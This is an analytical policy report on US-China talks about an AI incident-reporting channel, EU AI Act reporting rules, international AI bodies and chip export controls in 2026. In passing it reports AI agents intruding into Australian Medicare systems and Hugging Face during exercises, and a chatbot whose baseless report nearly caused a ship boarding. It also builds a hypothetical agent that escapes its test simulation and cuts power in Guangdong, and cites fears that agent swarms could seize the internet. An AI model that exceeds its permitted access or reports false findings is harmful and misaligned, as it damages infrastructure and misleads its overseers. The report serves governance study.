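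On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI part of the talks as the first dialogue on the subject under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Responsibility for the AI talks had therefore moved from diplomats and security officials to officials who mainly handle trade.

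It helps that Bessent and He speak regularly and have their leaders' attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI. When the two men spoke by video on November 6, the Chinese side complained about new American trade restrictions. AI does not appear in the Chinese summary of the call, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026).

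### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington in late September. Each government then published its own account. The table draws on the White House text in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and on Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese account |
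|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| What the channel covers | SI incidents | AI-related incidents |

The difference in names is mostly a matter of taste, but it could affect what officials decide to report. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese government has kept the old term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who took the word literally might exclude an accident with an ordinary chatbot. "AI-related incidents" could include a faked video or a crashed driverless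 car, which probably wouldn't count as the threats to national security that Bessent talked about.

The leaders also seem to want different things from the channel. Xi presents it as part of a wider partnership. At the White House, he argued that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Trump seems to see it more as a limited exception to competition. He was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

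### Did the November round take place?

Neither the United States nor China has announced a separate round of AI talks for November. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control of the technology. China had not publicly listed either topic. A week later, the governments still had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

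Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump's opening remarks dealt with Iran, energy and trade, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control at all times, but it does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

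Bessent described a more specific result the next day, telling the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Bessent also did not define "major", which would presumably include a missile strike on another country but might not include a drone picking its own target during a battle.

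BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. The "minimum guardrails" in the headline do not appear in the Chinese account, and BigGo Finance collects news from elsewhere, so the headline is weak evidence of a further agreement.

The Korea Times read the White House's promise of another exchange by November as referring to the leaders' own meeting. If so, the exchange took place in Shenzhen, and its only reported result is the understanding on military decisions. If the governments meant a separate meeting of officials, it probably had not happened by November 19, or it produced nothing they wanted to announce. That day, China's Commerce Ministry announced a November 13 video meeting of another new body, the Board of Trade, and it could easily have announced a meeting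 on AI as well. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as planned for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would a working channel need?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two countries should name contacts, agree on how to classify incidents and set procedures for emergencies. They also need a threshold for sending an alert, a duty to answer one, and a way for companies to report incidents. Little of this was public by early December.

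| Part of the channel | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Bessent and He lead the wider talks | Which offices send and receive alerts, and whether they have staff on duty at night |
| Threshold | Bessent has spoken of serious incidents and threats to national security | A definition, and who decides whether an event meets it |
| Classification | Nothing | Agreed categories and grades of severity |
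| Duty to answer | Bessent expects prompt alerts | Whether the recipient must reply, and how soon |
| Reports from companies | Nothing | Whether a developer must inform its government, and through which office |

Governments may have privately settled some details of how they would warn each other about AI incidents, and they have good reason not to publish the telephone numbers. But companies need to know the threshold for reporting an incident, because their engineers are likely to find out about one before any official does.

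The threshold is also a political problem. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, writes on the website Huxiu that the main dispute is over who decides what counts as a serious threat. China wants equal treatment and fears that the United States will set the definition alone. For example, American officials might demand a report whenever criminals use a Chinese model for hacking, but dismiss an American company's runaway agent as a minor fault. A shared list of examples would make it harder for either side to apply such a double standard.

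Before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese state-linked commentary account 玉渊谭天 said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators should decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens when a country fails to report. It also argued that without reports, the two countries will never build up a record of cases to learn from as the risks change.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would start with what he calls "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Officials would discuss a few worrying incidents, using public information where possible, before trying to negotiate detailed duties. They might compare whether each government would have reported the July intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and if so, to whom and how soon.

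Chan's plan is easier to start, and it would reveal disagreements about words such as "serious" while nothing was at stake. But it would not oblige a government to report an embarrassing incident. Even under a binding rule, governments might not report such incidents, because one government can't easily prove that another has hidden one. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now, citing the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of the data that such negotiations need. Regular reports, even voluntary ones, would supply some of that data.

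### A blackout in Guangdong

An American model has already entered a foreign government's computers by accident. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, so it was unlikely to mistake this for an attack.

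Suppose the same thing happens in China. At 10 a.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, which is 2 a.m. on Saturday in Guangdong, a company's agent starts a hacking exercise. Its testers believe it is working inside a simulation, but it has reached the network of a Chinese power company. It disconnects two substations, and part of a city loses electricity.

The AI company first has to notice the incident. In a hypothetical case, an engineer sees unusual traffic at noon on a Friday and stops the agent, but its logs are incomplete and nobody knows whose computers it entered. By evening, the team suspects they belong to a power company in China. The AI company's lawyers then point out that a written report could become evidence in a lawsuit, and they want to investigate over the weekend. If no law requires a report within hours, the company may not send a warning until Monday.

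Suppose the company calls the government that evening anyway. Someone there has to recognise that the call is a matter for the incident channel and find the official who can use it. The Treasury leads the talks, but it doesn't normally handle computer intrusions. Intelligence officials may object to sending an alert, because it would confirm that an American model can break into China's electricity network and perhaps reveal how. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, they can argue that a short blackout doesn't qualify. The decision may have to go to the White House.

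It is now Saturday afternoon in Guangdong. Chinese engineers have traced the intrusion to American addresses, and commanders are considering whether it was an attack. The Americans then send a message explaining that it was an accident. An attacker might send the same message, so the explanation alone is weak evidence. The Americans could make it more credible by including the addresses the agent used, the times of its actions, the files it left behind and the minute the company stopped it. Chinese engineers could check all of this against their own records.

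Chinese officials then have to decide whether to answer. A detailed reply would confirm which substations are vulnerable, so they may prefer to say nothing. Without a reply, the Americans would not know whether the message had reached anyone with authority, or whether China believed it. A duty to acknowledge receipt within an hour would solve part of this problem without revealing anything about the power network.

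In this example, most of the delay occurs inside the United States, before anyone uses the channel. A reporting deadline for companies and permission for a duty officer to send a short first alert would therefore help more than a faster connection between the capitals.

An incident involving a Chinese open-weight model would raise another difficulty. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and attacks American hospitals, Beijing may know less about the attack than the victims do. It would then be more useful for Washington to alert Beijing and ask for the developer's help.

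### Calls that nobody answered

Lim and Kok call the record of direct lines between the United States and China patchy. The two presidents have had a telephone link since 1998. In May 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week.

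China was also slow to respond or refused to talk during later crises. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone with authority. China suspended several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Six months later its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

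Better telephones would not have changed these outcomes, because Chinese leaders were angry or had not yet decided what to say, and taking a call might have looked like accepting the American explanation. In the Guangdong example, China would again be the injured party, so these cases give little reason to expect a quick answer.

Direct contact has worked better before anyone was hurt. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, by phone to assure him that none was coming. He reached Li again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. An AI alert may likewise have a better chance of getting through if it is sent when a company first loses track of its agent rather than after a blackout.

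A closer precedent dates from 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime. They also agreed on a hotline for problems with those requests. The agreement gave officials a stated duty to respond, but no such duty has yet been made public for the AI channel. The wider dialogue on cybercrime lapsed after 2017 as relations worsened, so even a well-designed channel may not last long without political support.

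The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and think. The AI channel could also use written alerts, with automatic receipts. A Chinese leader would not have to decide whether to answer the phone, and technical staff could start checking the details while their superiors considered a reply.

China has recently shown more interest in direct contact. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the White House saw the resumption of military talks as one of the main results of the 2023 summit. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* notes that in May 2026 the Chinese government called for better use of communication channels, including military ones. In September both governments also promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety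 channel* (2026). This is encouraging, but relations were unusually warm in 2026, and a hotline is most useful when relations are bad.

### Is shared vulnerability enough?

Sun argues that the two countries can set up an alert system without trusting each other, because it only requires them to accept that both are vulnerable. A government can gain by sending a warning even if it never receives one. In the Guangdong example, suppose American officials see a 10% chance that China will mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate, and a prompt warning would cut that chance to 4%. If retaliation would do 100 units of harm to the United States, the warning reduces the expected harm by 6 units. Officials should send it if revealing the secrets it contains would do less harm than that, whatever they think China would do in their place.

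A Tsinghua scholar cited by the newsletter aisafetychina fears that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which is a strong argument for reporting accidents. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as a shared vocabulary and exercises in which officials practise responding to an incident. An exercise based on a blackout would cost both countries very little and could reveal that nobody in the Treasury knew whom to call.

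A government that receives an alert still needs some reason to believe it, so details that its engineers can check are very important. Governments could also abuse the channel by inventing a fault in the hope that a rival will switch off a useful system, or by demanding explanations about a model mainly to learn how it works.

An incident from the spring of 2026 shows another limit. Wang retells a CNN report that, during the war with Iran, American special operations analysts used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the chatbot's report, the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped the operation.

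Wang suspects that this near miss led to the incident channel, because CNN published the story on September 18, two days before the talks in New York. The dates are weak evidence because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI. Neither government has linked the channel to the ship. The Pentagon declined to comment on the near miss, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed not to know about it.

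Both countries had an interest in avoiding that boarding, and it was prevented because a person checked the machine's work. An incident channel would probably not have prevented it. The officers who believed the report did not know there was an AI incident to disclose, and they would have been unlikely to warn Beijing about a secret operation. If the boarding had gone ahead, the channel might have helped afterwards, had the United States used it to admit the error before China chose a response.

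Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up the channel, but he questioned whether they would use it effectively. He also expects it to do little to slow the competition. Another weakness, according to Lim and Kok, is that it excludes companies.

### The cryptography warning of December

News of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography spread through existing channels. The companies told the US government, which told Britain. The two countries have shared the results of codebreaking since the Second World War, so they did not need a new agreement on AI. The public warning in December came last and left out the methods.

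Britain is the only foreign government known to have received a private briefing. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which belong to the same intelligence alliance, may have received one too. There is no public sign that the United States told China. VandeHei reported that the matter had been secret for months, so American officials probably knew about it when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen.

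Even a working incident channel might not have covered this case, because it was a laboratory discovery rather than an accident and had not yet harmed anyone. It would meet a reporting threshold based on dangerous capabilities, but not one based on damage. The two governments have not published a threshold of either kind.

They would also have needed a reason to use the channel. Chinese banks and companies that rely on the same algorithms are as exposed as American ones, so the vulnerability is shared in Sun's sense. But a government that knows of a weakness can use it to read other countries' messages, and it loses that advantage if it warns them. In the calculation above, the secret might be worth far more than 6. American officials also feared that China would steal the research, and Beijing would have learned where to look from even a short private warning.

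The United States gains nothing comparable by hiding an accident like the one in Guangdong, and silence could lead to retaliation. The channel is therefore more likely to carry news of accidents than of discoveries. That leaves out some of the most valuable risk information, including much of what the leading companies learn when they test unreleased models.

The US government's silence may also do harm later. Chinese developers are only months behind, so one of them could find the same weaknesses, or different ones, in 2027. The Chinese government would then have to decide whether to tell the United States, and its officials would remember that they had learned of the American discovery from a public announcement.

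## What can countries outside the two leaders do?

Countries that don't build frontier AI can buy access to it, build weaker models of their own, or download models that others publish. They have had less success in getting developers to tell them about dangers. The European Union has gone furthest by requiring developers by law to report serious incidents, but the reports are confidential.

### What they depend on

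Kazakhstan is in much the same position as many other countries. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry too. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Developers built the two main Kazakh-language models on weights that Meta published.

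A government that buys its AI abroad can test the models on sale, but it usually can't see unreleased models, the developer's own test results, or records of how criminals have misused a model elsewhere. If hackers in Brazil find a way to use a chatbot to attack banks, the American company that runs it may notice within hours, while the bank regulator in Kazakhstan may not hear about it until the same method works there.

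Some countries have more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea controls about 80% of the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to the consultancy BCG. The Gulf states have energy and money, and Britain has many of the best researchers. India has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users and is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

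Countries would struggle to trade most of these advantages for risk information. If South Korea withheld memory chips until American developers shared their test results, its own companies would lose a lot of money and Washington might retaliate. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the United States some control over who can buy them.

When a government buys a model for its hospitals or approves a foreign data centre, it could require the supplier to warn it about serious faults within, say, two days. India could probably get suppliers to agree to this on its own, while Kazakhstan might have to bargain jointly with its neighbours.

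### Four strategies and their costs

Countries outside the two leaders can help joint research most by pooling computers and staff. The EU plans to have 19 "AI factories" (shared supercomputers with support services) by 2027. Brazil's AI plan supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), an article from the British think tank Chatham House. An African initiative develops models in local languages and lets customers pay in local currencies.

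Researchers who share a computer can repeat each other's tests, and Kenya's institute had no documented way to do this after the joint exercises. But pooling computing resources is expensive, and the resulting systems are small by American standards. BCG projects that in 2026 alone, the largest American cloud companies will invest more than three times what the EU's €200 billion AI programme will invest over several years. Sharing a computer also does not give researchers access to anyone else's warnings about risks.

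Building a national model can give a country engineers who know how large models fail, can judge whether a foreign developer's reassurances are plausible, and have findings of their own to trade. But the French company Mistral, the EU's main hope, has only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue, and its models are three to ten months behind the frontier. Japan's Rakuten has the more modest aim of adapting its models to Japanese language and culture.

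Teams that adapt someone else's weights, as the Kazakh developers did, learn less about training a model and may inherit the original model's flaws. A country that did catch up would become another competitor, which usually makes the race more dangerous in the theoretical models.

Other governments try to secure access by aligning with one of the two powers. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to protect the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 25 signatories by October 2026, but its declaration is not binding. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the initiative's first planned grants would pay for a system to speed up and track shipments, starting in Panama. That system might help a country get its chips sooner, but it would not help anyone learn about a dangerous model.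 Japan has sought influence through investment, and the Japanese company SoftBank has put more than $60 billion into OpenAI.

The June export order against Anthropic showed that allies' access is not guaranteed. An alliance can still help a country get a secret warning, as Britain did about the weaknesses in cryptography, but signing a declaration does not get a new member of Pax Silica the same treatment.

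BCG expects neutrality to become harder as American and Chinese chips and software grow less compatible. Kazakhstan has so far avoided choosing a side. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and, three weeks later, the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By late October it was still the only country in both, so its example is weak evidence that others could do the same.

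Open-weight models are usually the cheapest option. In May 2026, a million tokens cost $1.71 on Kimi K2.6, China's best model, and $11.25 on GPT-5.5, the best American one. Researchers in different countries can also work on the same weights without fear of losing access. But the developer doesn't know everyone who has a copy, so it can't warn them all when someone finds a flaw.

Chinese models also raise doubts about safety and future supply. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, notes in its collection *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that studies have found some of them easier to jailbreak than comparable Western models. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can run, and that Chinese developers make almost no visible profit from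 theirs. If they stopped publishing weights, a country that relied on their models could keep its old copies but would gradually fall behind.

Segal notes that countries outside the two leaders hope using AI throughout their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. If they are right, a cheap model that is a few months old may be good enough for most purposes. But a country that uses AI in every hospital and bank could also suffer more harm from a fault it hasn't been told about.

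### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and write technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

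The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it causes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
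- serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report of an incident. Developers have two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that sign the code also give the AI Office a report on the risks of each of these models.

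Most major developers have signed the code, although Meta refused. Chatham House warns that the code is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it is not binding. But a company that abandoned it would still have to report serious incidents, because the Act itself requires this, though the code's deadlines would no longer apply. The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months, but these are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

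Under Article 78 of the Act, officials must keep the information confidential. They may share it with a regulator outside the EU if an agreement between the two sides protects it well enough. Suppose a model disables part of Spain's power grid, its developer tells the AI Office within two days, and a power company in Kenya uses the same model. The Commission could send the confidential details to Kenya's regulator only under such an agreement. Without one, it could at most issue a warning that omitted those details. The EU could negotiate these agreements without US or Chinese approval.

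The Act is less useful for dangers that have not yet caused harm. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI probably had no duty to report the weaknesses in cryptography as serious incidents.

### What the international bodies can do

None of the main international bodies can force a developer or a government to disclose anything.

| Body | Who takes part | Powers | Information it receives | Results by early December 2026 | The two leaders |
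|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 nations, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Reviews the science | Mainly published research | Full reports in 2025 and 2026 | China takes part; the US did not back the 2026 edition |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Issues an annual report that does not prescribe policy | Existing research | A preliminary report | China supports it; the US voted against it |
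| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies and other groups | Discusses policy | The panel's report, speeches and written submissions | A summary by the co-chairs | China took part; the US objects to it but sent an official |
| AI summits | Countries and companies invited by the host | Issue voluntary declarations | What participants choose to present | Declarations and company promises | Both endorsed the 2026 declaration |
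| WAICO | 38 founding members | Its Council can take decisions once the agreement is in force | No incident reports required under its listed functions | A founding agreement | China leads it; the US is not a member |

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to the British government's page on the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the report should record where experts disagree and why. A small country that can't employ 100 specialists gets a good summary of the science for free, but it can't learn from the report about anything a developer has kept secret.

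The UN panel has the same limitation. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it reviews existing research and leaves out military uses of AI. No more than two members may have the same nationality or employer. The Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but the United States demanded a vote when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The United States lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

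The panel warned in its preliminary report of July 2026 that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear. It found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The two groups study much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they worked from separate evidence.

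The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked building up countries' own skills and equipment first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, because a government without engineers can't do much with a technical warning. But it means the governments with the most to gain from risk information did not make it their first demand. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

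More countries now take part in the AI summits, but they commit to less. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries endorsed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Seoul promises are probably more useful to outsiders, because anyone can read the plans and check whether the companies follow them.

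### China's new organisation

Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the agreement had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China's legislators voted for it on November 6, Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports.

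Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement takes effect after only three countries have ratified it. A Council meeting requires two-thirds of the members to be present, and if they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone. If all 38 founding members ratified, at least 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, a decision without consensus would need 18 votes.

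WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to train people, coordinate technical standards, encourage joint work on open-source software, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Its functions include sharing good practice, but Magliveras lists no duty to report incidents, so it could help joint research more than the sharing of risk information. Members will pay annual contributions, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals.

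China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Blablová suspects that WAICO mainly brings together projects China was already running with individual countries. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 worries that its training and standards will make state control of information seem normal. Both could be right, since existing projects can still spread China's approach to governing technology. Blablová suggests that WAICO could also help make Chinese models safer if its members insisted on stricter tests.

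### Can smaller groups go first?

Chatham House argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes enforceable global agreements on AI politically impossible for now. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has no incentive to accept limits in a treaty. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training. Other countries want technology from one or both and are reluctant to demand strict rules, while international bodies can't compel anyone. Chatham House thinks that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is obvious.

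This is a strong argument about treaties that need inspectors, although cryptographic proofs may eventually allow some checks without access to the weights. The incident channel between the two powers is not a counterexample, since neither can force the other to send an alert. But the argument is weaker against arrangements that need no enforcement, because a country can benefit from its neighbour's warning even if neither has any power over Washington or Beijing.

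In its article on the UN, Chatham House proposes that smaller groups begin with shared terms, comparable categories of risk, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Costa Rica suggested at the Geneva Dialogue that countries could agree on a minimum version by 2027. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a paper from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School based on 714 policy documents from international organisations, also favours cooperation in specific areas over a comprehensive agreement on principles.

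Suppose 20 countries each record two cases a month in which an AI agent impersonates the tax office and empties someone's bank account. In each country, this looks like the work of a local gang. If the police all record the model, the method and the language in the same way, a shared database will show 40 cases a month with a common pattern. The countries can then jointly ask the developer to fix the fault, which will be harder to ignore than a request from one government. If criminals are using an open-weight model, the police may know more about the fraud than the developer does, which gives these countries information they can trade.

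Such a group still can't find out what developers learn before they release a model. It may also add to the confusion, since the UN panel has already counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument. Even close partners can struggle to keep such work going. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed incident sharing in France in June 2026, but their declarations did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI companies.

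Even if Chatham House is right that binding rules will come only after a crisis, smaller groups of countries can prepare for one. When nuclear operators founded their worldwide association after Chernobyl, they could copy an existing American one. If some countries were already exchanging reports of AI incidents when a crisis came, their system could likewise serve as a model.

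## Does protecting a national lead help or hinder cooperation?

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. It was still tightening those limits in 2026, when the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, so chip controls do not rule out cooperation. Supporters think the controls help cooperation by giving the United States time and bargaining power. Critics think they hinder it by leading Beijing to see American talk of safety as a way to hold China back.

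### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's in Taiwan, make with American technology.

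BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the export controls are meant to keep China from using critical technologies to modernise its military. Since November 2023, companies with headquarters in China have needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS reminded exporters of this on May 31 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The rule left a gap, because a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy Nvidia chips for its own data centre in Malaysia could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

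American controls on AI exports have tightened and then loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 it opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge each application for such a licence separately instead of presuming that they will refuse it.

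Under the conditions listed in the Federal Register, a manufacturer may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

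A new rule closed most of the rental gap on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 760 H100s, or a quarter of one percent of the Colossus 1 data centre. Sites that work together as a single system count as one. Data centres already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, or they face further restrictions.

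The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless an American company owns the buyer. This could affect joint testing of AI models, because Singapore's institute led all three of the International Network's joint exercises and might now need American permission to buy new chips. A joint safety experiment on a few hundred rented chips could still fall below the limit for remote access, as long as the data centre had few other Chinese customers.

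### What the controls have done to Chinese compute

China probably has less than a tenth of the world's compute, even counting smuggled chips. Export controls probably explain part of this, but American companies also spend far more on data centres, so China's share would be smaller than America's even without them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's fullest case for a protected lead, notes that leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of compute as a main constraint. One executive called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge". These admissions are fairly good evidence, since a company gains little by telling customers and investors that it is short of chips.

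The controls have also not fully kept restricted chips from Chinese companies. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The November rule targets this second route.

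It is too early to see the rule's effect on Chinese compute. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays one research firm's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Some of these deals may go ahead once the companies have licences. The firm also thinks Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them in foreign data centres. This would make sense under the new limit, because training needs many connected chips, while a company can serve users from smaller, separate sites.

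Critics have long warned that export controls would push China to build its own chip industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China. Anthropic replies that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls, and cites a forecast that Huawei's output, already small, will shrink further relative to Nvidia's. Both can be right. Huawei may grow quickly because Chinese customers have few alternatives, and still fall further behind Nvidia.

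If American and Chinese companies used different chips, some kinds of cooperation would be harder, even if the Chinese chips were slower. Suppose American engineers build a device into Nvidia's chips that can prove how much compute a company used to train a model. It wouldn't work for a model that a Chinese company trained on Huawei's chips. The two countries would need a second device for those chips, and each would need a reason to trust the other's device.

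### What a lead could buy

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for a slowdown, continued chip controls and cooperation with China. He wants a slowdown partly because, he says, AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer of 2026, and this could outrun people's ability to control it. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July also alarmed him. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

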